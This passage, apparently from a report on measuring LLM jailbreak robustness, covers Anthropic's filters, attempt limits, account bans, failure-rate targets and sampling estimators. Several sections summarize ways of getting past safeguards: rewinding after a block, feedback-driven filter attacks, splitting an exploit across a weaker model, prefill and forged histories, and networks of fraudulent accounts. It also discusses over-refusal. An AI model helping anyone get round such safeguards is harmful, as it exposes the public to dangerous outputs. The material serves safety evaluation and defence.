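Overblocking was worst in biology, where the filter blocked almost every query to Fable 5 at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable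 for professional drug development.

In cybersecurity, the margin grew at first. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic responded with a filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so programmers were putting up with the extra false alarms for a fairly small gain in safety. By September, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, that model raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps strong filters in both fields, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations with a legitimate need to apply for the less restricted Mythos.

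### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a filter flags a request in the Claude apps, a weaker Opus model answers it and the app tells the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. Falling back to the weaker model makes false alarms much less disruptive, because the user still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic can use a wider safety margin.

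With a fallback, a harmful answer can arrive by two routes:

joint failure rate = P(strong model fails and filter misses it) + P(filter flags) × P(weaker model fails on a flagged request)

The second term can be larger than the first, particularly if the weaker model has looser safeguards. The fallback therefore mainly reduces the harm each failure can do, and may not reduce the number of failures. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depends on this reduction in harm. The model's filters fired so consistently in cybersecurity tests that the company judged Fable 5 to be no more useful to attackers than Opus 4.8, which took over when they fired. In one test of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model may already have done useful work.

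If a company tells users when a filter has blocked them, attackers can use that information too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated attack that got past some of the strongest filters in use. The only feedback it needed was whether the filter had flagged each attempt. A company could withhold this information, but then honest users wouldn't know why an answer was poor. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

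### Testing with a rewind button

Editing features let an attacker rewind to just before a block and try something else, and a test that forbids this can make a filter look stronger than it is. In a public competition, testers made about 100,000 attempts against filters very similar to Fable 5's. They found two methods that each worked on one task and none that worked generally. But Anthropic notes that the testers couldn't rewind the conversation after a block and had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation.

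Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns with the target model and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the filter stopped it. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both of which had their usual, weaker safeguards. This is the more relevant result for a product with an edit button. Anthropic repeated the test on Fable 5.1 with revised tasks and found it about as robust as Fable 5.

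Outside testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacking computer systems within a few hours. After about two more days, it got the model through several steps of some longer tasks, but not reliably through a whole one. The firm Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests and never got a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions it did get one by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and having a weaker model do the critical parts. A filter that checks one conversation at a time is poorly suited to detecting this kind of splitting.

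### Limits on attempts

If a model fails on a request once in 1,000 samples, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. If the company allows only 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Adding the filter from the first example lowers it to about 0.02%, if the filter's misses are spread evenly.

How effective a limit is depends on what it counts. A limit of 20 per message resets when the user edits the message, so ten edits allow 200 further attempts and a chance of about 18%. Edits don't reset a limit per account, but if it resets every day, a user who keeps trying for a month gets 600 attempts and a 45% chance. A limit per account over a long period is stricter, but unless the provider can recognize attempts at the same goal, it will also restrict people who just use the product a lot.

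Counting refusals and filter flags instead of attempts avoids most of that problem. Someone who regenerates a poem 30 times triggers none. The company has to keep the count in its own records and add it up across every branch of a conversation, because editing removes the refused turn from the context. It also has to allow for attempts that nobody notices. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed and f the chance that it draws a flag. If the company closes the account at the k-th flag, the chance that the user succeeds first is:

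P(success before k flags) = 1 − (f / (f + s))^k

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success (s) and the limit is 20 flags, the user succeeds 2% of the time when nearly every failed attempt is flagged, but 18% of the time when only one in ten is. In general, a limit of k flags allows about k/f attempts, where f is the fraction of failed attempts that are flagged.

Attempt limits do little to prevent common failures, such as the one answer in five that supports the man's belief about his sister. Even with three attempts, he has a 49% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and a limit of three would irritate almost everyone else. To protect him, the company has to lower p, the chance of failure on each attempt.

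Limits also apply to each person separately. If 1,000 people each make 20 attempts at the same request, about 20 of them will succeed, and any one of them can post the answer.

### Monitoring accounts

A company can respond to repeated flags without closing the account. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes these filters after a period with few or no violations. While the filters are in place, further attempts are less likely to succeed, and a wrongly flagged user is harmed less than they would be by a ban.

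Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Users made 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Many of their accounts were probably disposable, but some may have belonged to people who gave up.

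Disposable accounts are the main weakness of any limit. Ten accounts with 20 attempts each raise the chance of a harmful answer in the running example from 2% to 18%, and 50 accounts raise it to 63%. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. With 20 attempts each, 20,000 accounts could make 400,000 attempts, enough for a 98% chance of a harmful answer even at a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

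Those companies wanted Claude's abilities rather than forbidden answers, and few individuals could run such a network. But the case shows that an attempt limit has to cover groups of linked accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing and similar requests, and has built tools to detect such coordination. Monitoring many exchanges together also helps against automated attacks on filters. Davies and colleagues' attack is hard to stop in any single exchange, but the search for a working method sets off many flags.

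### When the user has the weights

These measures work only when a company runs the model. Once people can download the weights, they can leave out the filter, including a probe that reads the model's internal activity. There is no account to monitor or ban, no switch to a weaker model, and no limit on attempts beyond the user's time and hardware. Angell and colleagues drew over three million answers from each open-weight model they tested. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still apply filters and limits to its own customers, but anyone they inconvenience can run the model elsewhere. The only protection in the download is what training put into the weights, and users can remove that by editing them.

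## Setting a per-sample failure target

A developer can use the formula for repeated attempts to work backwards from the risk it will accept to how rarely the model must fail on a single sample. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what counts as harm, how hard people will try and which contexts the model has to withstand. Reasonable answers can lead to targets that differ by a factor of millions.

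### From a tolerated risk to a target

The developer first has to define the harm in enough detail that a judge could apply the definition to an answer. "Unsafe content" is too broad, because it covers both a rude joke and instructions for making nerve gas. A single target for both would be far too strict for the joke or far too lax for the nerve gas.

The second step is to choose ε, the highest chance of success by a determined user that the developer will accept. One way is to divide the number of successes the developer could accept by the estimated number of people who will seriously try. If 1,000 people will try in a year and the developer could accept one success, ε is 0.1%.

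The next quantity is N, the number of attempts such a user can make. Someone who clicks regenerate every 15 seconds for an hour makes 240 attempts. A script can make 10,000 on a $100 budget if each attempt costs a cent. Edits and prefilled replies also count as attempts. A cap on attempts lowers N only if the user can't get around it with more accounts.

The target follows from requiring that the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is no more than ε:

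1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ ε

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N) ≈ ε/N

The table gives the highest failure rate per sample that meets each combination, rounded.

| Tolerated risk (ε) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
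| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A model that fails once in 1,000 samples meets a 1% failure tolerance for a user who samples ten times, but not for a user who samples 100 times.

The shortcut ε/N is never too lax, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed N × p. This holds even if the attempts use different contexts or build on one another, as long as no context has a failure rate above ε/N. The shortcut is somewhat too strict when ε is large. For a 50% tolerance and ten attempts, it gives a target of 1 in 20, when 1 in 15 would be enough.

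### The worst context, not the average one

A determined user looks for contexts where the model is weak, so the target has to hold in the worst context that the product's features let a user build. The average failure rate over many requests can be low even when the rate in that context is high.

Rewording a request can change whether a model meets its failure target. In the paraphrase test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed about once in 7 million samples on one question and about once in 700 on its worst paraphrase. With a target of 1 failure in 10,000 samples, the model's failure rate is about 1/700 of the target on the original question and about 14 times the target on the paraphrase.

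A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated set of contexts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from random numbers and estimated how often models respond with extremely long or repetitive text. Estimates for the same model varied substantially with the method of generating prompts. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare whichever set of prompts a tester uses. They studied wasteful answers, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous ones.

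Nobody can search every possible context for the worst one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead find the failure rate that only 1 query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest rate in a random set of n queries. For a user who tries 100 random wordings, this is the 99th percentile of failure rates, and for one who tries 10,000 it is the 99.99th.

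Real attackers don't choose at random, though. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined publicly known tricks into attacks and called an attack "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that an experienced tester chose, 77% were universal against Grok and 46.2% against Gemini. A developer who treats the random combinations as typical would badly underestimate users who know, or can look up, which tricks tend to work.

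Adding a feature can make a model miss its target even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% risk of failure over 100 attempts, so the target is 1 failure in 10,000 attempts. The failure rates in this table are invented.

| Features the product offers | Failure rate in the worst context | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | Yes |
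| Regenerate and full history editing | 1 in 500 | 18% | No |
| Regenerate, full history editing and prefill | 1 in 2 | Over 99.99% | No |

Each new feature only adds contexts, so the worst failure rate cannot fall. To offer history editing here, the developer would have to make the model 20 times more reliable on forged histories or limit the user to five attempts.

If a product limits some features more than others, the developer can add up the risks from each feature instead of applying one target everywhere. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, 100 ordinary attempts use up half of a 1% tolerance. The other half would cover five prefilled attempts at a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

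### Counting failures across all users

The calculation so far protects against one determined person. A company with millions of users also has to consider how many failures will occur in total:

expected failures = users × attempts per user × p

If 5 million people each make two relevant attempts a month and p is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect 1,000 failures a month. The expected total is the same whether a few people make many of those attempts or many people make a few each. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which averages one failure a day.

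In this calculation, p should be the average failure rate over the requests people actually send, including any edits and prefills. Using the worst-context rate would greatly overstate the total, because most people never create that context. But the total can be large even when the worst-context rate is low. Jones and colleagues point out that small risks on every query can add up to a serious one over a large enough deployment.

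This population view suits harms that accumulate, such as insults, bad medical advice or encouragement of delusions, and harms to people who never wanted the harmful answer. It is less informative about rare catastrophes, because an average of 0.1 disasters a year may sound small to someone used to counting complaints.

### The price of a success

For attackers who pay for each attempt, the developer can convert the failure rate into money:

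expected spending per success = price of one attempt / p

At a cent per attempt and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker spends $100 on average to get one success. Half of attackers would succeed for $69 or less. If the model failed a tenth as often, the average would rise to $1,000, which might deter a bored teenager but not a criminal group that expects to steal far more.

The usual attack success rate leaves this cost out. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the metric counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the attacker's whole budget. The paper proposes subtracting up to 0.2 from each success, depending on how much of the budget the attack needed. This helps to rank attacks, but a success that uses the whole budget still scores 0.8, so a developer also needs the cost in dollars to judge who could afford the attack.

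Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the minimum costs they inferred for those two imply that the cost varies more than a hundredfold across models. The estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

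These figures greatly overstate the cost of a reusable attack. If someone spends $278 finding an attack and uses it to get 100 answers, the search costs less than $3 per answer, and anyone who copies the attack from a forum pays nothing for the search. The simple formula fits regeneration best, because a lucky sample doesn't lower the cost of the next one.

The cost view is most useful for crimes with a financial motive, where the developer can compare the price with the likely profit or the cost of hiring an expert. It is nearly useless for a user in distress, who can click a few more times for free.

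### Can the user recognize a success?

Drawing many answers helps only if the user can tell which one to keep. Suppose a share g of the answers that seem to help are actually correct, and checking each one costs k. Writing c for the price of an attempt, and p now for the chance that an attempt produces an answer that seems to help, the expected cost of one correct answer is:

(c/p + k) / g

With c at one cent, p at 1 in 10,000 and perfect, free checking, the cost is the same $100 as before. If only one answer in ten is correct and each check requires a $5,000 experiment, the cost rises to $51,000. A user who can't check answers has to guess which one is correct, and their chance of being right stays at g however many answers they draw.

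Some attackers can easily tell when they have succeeded. A person who wants an insult can see that they have one, and a hacker can run a program to see if it breaks into a test machine. But a novice who wants to make a weapon may not be able to tell a wrong instruction from a right one. An expert could spot the error but needs the model's help less.

Anthropic takes this into account in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The scale rates techniques for getting past a model's safeguards from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

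- capability gain, meaning how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, meaning how many kinds of attack it helps with
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily attackers can find the technique

The capability score falls if a technique produces many outputs, only some of which work, and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones do, because the attacker must still supply judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

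This discount applies when the answers that aren't refusals are unreliable, but it shouldn't apply just because the model usually refuses. A user who gets 9,999 refusals and one correct answer needs no expertise to pick out the answer, and a script could do it for them. Regenerating would also score high on discoverability, since everyone can see the button.

Anthropic can raise a technique's level above its calculated score, but can't lower it. It may raise the level, for example, when a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable. This exception suits repeated sampling because a failure of that kind only has to happen once to cause the harm, however rare it is.

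A developer could use the scale to set ε, although Anthropic doesn't. If each level is about five times worse than the last, a developer that accepts a 10% risk at level 1 could accept 2% at level 2, 0.4% at level 3 and 0.08% at level 4. The developer would have to base the level on capability gain and breadth alone, because the other two axes measure how easily an attack succeeds, which N and p already cover.

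The poor quality of jailbroken answers may also give less protection in future. Timm and colleagues note that earlier research found a "jailbreak tax", a loss of quality in answers users get by defeating safeguards, but that newer work finds this loss disappears as models become more capable. A developer that relies on a low g would need to remeasure g for every new model.

### Three harms, three targets

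The choices of ε and N in this table are illustrations, and another developer could defend different ones.

| | Mildly offensive text | Encouragement of self-harm | Expert help with a mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk per determined user | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Attempts | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Target per sample | 1 in 15 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Can the user recognize a success? | Yes | Not needed for harm | Often not |

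**Mildly offensive text.** Someone who regenerates ten times to get a crude joke about their boss gains little, since they could have written one themselves. A 50% chance of success is tolerable, and the developer needn't worry much about forged histories, because a user who writes half the insult gains little from having the model finish it. People who ask for something else do need protection from unwanted insults. If they have 10 million conversations a day and the developer accepts 1,000 unwanted insults a day, the target is 1 in 10,000, much stricter than the 50% tolerated for people who ask for an insult.

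A person in crisis may regenerate answers or edit the conversation without trying to get around the model's safeguards. Any answer that encourages self-harm can hurt them, even if they weren't looking for it, so the difficulty of recognizing a successful attempt doesn't protect them.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. According to Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, the industry doesn't agree on how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond appropriately. Openly encouraging suicide is clearly a failure, but omitting a helpline may not be. Combining the two in one rate would hide the worse failure among many minor ones, so they need separate targets.

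Context matters a lot in these conversations. Anthropic tested its late-2025 models on single messages, on longer test conversations and on real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. In the last test, the new model had to continue from the older model's replies as if they were its own. The table shows the share of responses that weren't appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
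|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Longer test conversation | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 64% | 27% | 9% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were nearly identical on single messages, but Sonnet did three times worse when it had to recover from a bad history. The tests used different scenarios, so the history may not explain the whole difference between rows. The rates of inappropriate responses also count milder faults, such as refusing too much, and average over many situations, so they can't show how far the models are from a 1 in 10,000 target for open encouragement. They do show that testing on single messages is the wrong way to check that target.

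Even that target may be too lax. If 100,000 people at risk each see ten answers in a month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100 failures. The developer would need a rate of 1 in a million to expect only one. The developer should therefore base the target for this harm on the expected number of failures across everyone at risk, even though each person makes only a few attempts.

**Expert help with a mass-casualty weapon.** Jones and colleagues note that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are highest. Suppose the developer wants at most a 1% chance that anyone gets this help and expects 100 people to try seriously. Each person can then have at most a 0.01% chance of success. A person with $1,000 could make 100,000 attempts at one cent each, so the target failure rate is 1 in a billion per attempt.

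An attacker would usually need several correct answers. This requirement helps the defender little if the attacker can recognize each success, because they can collect the answers one at a time, and ten answers take only about ten times as many attempts as one. If they can't recognize successes, errors accumulate. When each of ten answers is 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 35%. But the attacker might use another model to check the answers, so a developer would be unwise to relax the target much because of accumulating errors.

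### Are such targets attainable?

No developer could sample a model enough to confirm a failure rate of 1 in a billion directly, and no current model is likely to meet that rate in every context. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that people have found universal attacks on even the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had resisted all 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tried, but these were fixed in advance, whereas many of the strongest attacks adapt to the model's replies.

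The target applies to the whole product, so a developer can make it easier to meet without changing the model. If filters and account monitoring cut the weapon-seeker to 20 attempts, the target becomes 1 in 200,000. If the filter also misses only 1 in 100 of the model's failures on that request, the model can fail once in 2,000 samples and still meet the target. Removing prefill or history editing also rules out some of the worst contexts. A developer facing an impossible target has reason to make changes like these or to admit that it is accepting a higher risk.

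The large differences between current models also suggest that many companies could do much better. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defense, much of it using methods that developers have described publicly.

### The cost of strictness

A more serious objection is that strict targets lead to over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Developers can often reduce failures by making the model or its filters stricter, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a change that catches every harmful request but blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless ones turns away about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

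The increase in unnecessary refusals is sometimes smaller. Anthropic's self-harm tests also measured how often models refused harmless questions, such as those about suicide prevention research. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, inappropriate answers to single risky messages fell from 2.8% to 1.4%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from zero to 0.075%. Taken at face value, these rates would mean about five extra refusals for each failure avoided if harmless messages were 100 times as common as risky ones. Most people would accept that many extra refusals to prevent a self-harm failure, but few would accept them to prevent a crude joke.

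Strictness can also make a model unpleasant to use even when it doesn't refuse. In a test of whether models would correct course after earlier flattery or agreement, Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. Someone who wants comments on a wedding speech may not need the same pushback as the man who thinks his sister is poisoning him.

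Over-refusal is therefore a good reason not to apply one strict target to everything. A developer can reserve the strictest targets for a few narrowly defined harms, where it can justify many false alarms, and accept frequent failures where the harm is slight. It should also limit refusals of harmless requests and report the rate of those refusals alongside the failure rate, because a model that refuses everything would meet any failure target.

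### When help is available elsewhere

Some refusals achieve little because the user can get the same help from a search engine or another model. Anthropic's severity scale therefore measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone had found the flaw, a technique that got a model to find it would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same technique and output would rate zero.

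This is a sound reason to relax a target for information that is already easy to find. Timm and colleagues' results suggest a harder case, in which an attacker can get equivalent help from Grok 4.5 after a $58 search. If so, making a stronger model a thousand times more expensive to attack may not protect anyone from the harmful tasks that Grok can do. It still protects people from the harmful tasks that only the stronger model can do, and the developer should apply its strictest target to those.

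But each company can make the same excuse about the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The argument also works poorly for self-harm, because a person who could find encouragement on a forum is still worse off if they get it from a model they trust.

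### Published targets

Developers have published very few numerical failure targets. xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, set one in its December 2025 safety framework, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release, on a test developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The framework didn't specify a number of attempts. If the model had a 5% chance of answering each question on any attempt, a user would have an even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. If it always answered the same 5% of questions and refused the rest, a user would need only one attempt at any of those it answered.

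*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same figure, objects that xAI didn't specify whether the target applied to users who try to trick the model. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June 2026 no longer contains the figure or any other numerical threshold, and refers instead to keeping risks "acceptable".

Timm and colleagues set out FAR.AI's minimum standard, a numerical test from outside the companies. The test is for attacks that work on at least 75% of requests in a dangerous field, so a model could pass while failing on many individual requests. Timm and colleagues say that how much robustness models actually need is a complex question.

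It is hard to find a company or regulator document that sets a target with both a tolerated risk and a number of attempts. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored all of them below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The review describes European Union and California rules that require large developers to produce such frameworks, but it mentions no required failure rate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) similarly criticizes Anthropic's requirements for deploying its more dangerous models as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols.

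The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that the industry avoids numerical limits on risk because, although they measure risk directly, future harms are so uncertain that the limits are hard to apply reliably. A per-sample target avoids part of this problem, since a developer can estimate p without predicting whether anyone will build a weapon. The uncertainty remains in ε and N, but a developer can state its assumptions about them for others to dispute. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Outsiders could notice that xAI had dropped its 1 in 20 limit only because xAI had published it.

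## Checking that a model meets the target

The simplest way to test whether a model meets the target is to draw many samples from one context and count the failures. This method needs the fewest assumptions, but very low targets require an enormous number of samples.

### How many clean samples are enough?

Suppose a tester draws n samples from a context and finds no failures. This doesn't prove that the failure rate p is zero, but it makes high values unlikely, because the chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

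(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. So 300 clean samples support the claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 100, 30,000 support fewer than 1 in 10,000, and 3 million support fewer than 1 in a million. At a cent per sample, the 3-million-sample test costs $30,000 for a single context.

Each observed failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n for one failure and 6.3/n for two. The tester has to choose n in advance, because someone who keeps drawing until the latest 30,000 samples contain no failures will eventually pass a model that fails too often.

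A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target will fail 26% of these tests, and if tested in 100 contexts, it will almost certainly fail in at least one. A more practical test allows up to ten failures but draws almost six times as many samples, which gives the same upper bound on the failure rate. For a target of 1 in 10,000, that means 170,000 samples per context instead of 30,000. The same model would then pass in all 100 contexts more than 99.9% of the time.

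All the samples have to come from the same context, because clean answers to three million different requests would put an upper bound only on the average failure rate across those requests.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request partly to check a cheaper method, importance sampling. The tester makes a less safe version of the model, draws answers from that version, and gives each harmful answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to write it. With k answers y₁ to yₖ from context c, the estimate is:

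estimated p = (1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ | c) / Q(yᵢ | c)] × h(yᵢ)

P is the probability of the answer under the original model, and Q is its probability under the less safe version. The judge's verdict, h, is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are only three possible answers, and the original model fails once in 10,000 samples:

| Answer | Probability under the original model (P) | Probability under the less safe version (Q) | Weight (P/Q) |
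|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.00027 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Ten draws from the less safe version might give answer A three times, answer B twice and a refusal five times. The refusals count as zero, and the weights of the other five draws add up to 0.001. Dividing by ten gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A less typical set of draws, with four refusals, four of A and two of B, would give 0.00013, which is still close. Sampling from the original model would take an average of 10,000 draws to find one failure.

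Angell and colleagues made their less safe versions by weakening the internal activity linked to refusing. If they weakened it too much, the answers no longer resembled the original model's failures and the estimates became erratic. To avoid this, they blended the two models' token probabilities, and could also let the less safe version write only the first few tokens before the original model continued. This works much like a prefill and probably helps for the same reason.

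The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues say the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is the relevant failure in the case of the man who believes his sister is poisoning him.

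Cutting 3 million samples twentyfold still leaves 150,000 per context. The reduction should grow as failures get rarer, because the number of samples needed depends mainly on how well the less safe version imitates the original model's failures. But there is little direct evidence for this at very low failure rates, because the main comparison left out requests on which 10,000 ordinary samples had found no failures. The method would be most useful for those requests. One of the estimates for Phi-4 is 5 failures in a trillion samples, which is too low a rate to check by ordinary sampling.

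The estimate can also be badly wrong without looking wrong. Suppose answer B made up nearly all of the original model's failures, but the less safe version wrote it only once in 10,000 draws. A test with 1,000 draws would usually miss B and give a steady estimate that was far too low. Ordinary sampling doesn't have this problem, so it makes sense to check the most important contexts with both methods.

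Importance sampling needs access to the model's parameters, which developers have but outside testers of closed models usually don't. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only prefill and token probabilities. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but have tested the method only on single messages to models that don't reason before answering.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

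Importance sampling makes each context cheaper to test, but users will send far more prompts than anyone can test. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst of those prompts will be from the riskiest ones in a smaller set. They first convert each prompt's failure rate into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share tends to fall along a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Among n prompts, the riskiest should be roughly where S equals 1/n, so:

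ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The paper's final formula for the score has the sign of b reversed, but the line before it gives the version above.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst failure rate by the same proportion. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and the tenth riskiest has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%. Reducing it by a third again gives 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. (This example draws the line through two points instead of ten.) The model would just meet a target of 1 in 10,000 on the test set, but would miss it by a factor of about 20 once users had sent ten times as many prompts.

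Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on older Claude models, with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

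On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000, and a tenfold safety margin would not cover them. Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less compute than sampling whole answers, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But they usually drew only 100 answers per prompt, so they could measure only fairly common failures. To estimate the ten starting rates for a safe model, testers would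 need importance sampling or a similar method.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a related forecast. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict how likely the rest were to include a request with a failure rate above a given level, and the predictions were close. However, they had split the set at random, which made the two parts very similar, so requests from a new group of users would be a harder test.

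### Predicting success at 1,000 attempts from 100

A developer may also want to know how the success rate over a whole set of requests will grow with more attempts. SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues built on the Beta distribution of failure rates, estimates this from a small number of attempts at each request. The tester counts the successes, fits α (which sets how slowly the last requests give way) and starts from the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts:

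1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the simulated set described earlier, α was 0.4 and 26.4% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. The formula predicts that 10.5% will still be unbroken after 1,000, and the exact figure is 10.6%.

The simpler method that Feng and colleagues used for comparison treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, the method treats the request as unbreakable, even though the true success rate could easily be 1 in 500. SABER's fit allows for this uncertainty. Feng and colleagues' simulations also suggest that, for a fixed total number of samples, making about ten attempts at each of many requests gives a better estimate of α than making many attempts at a few.

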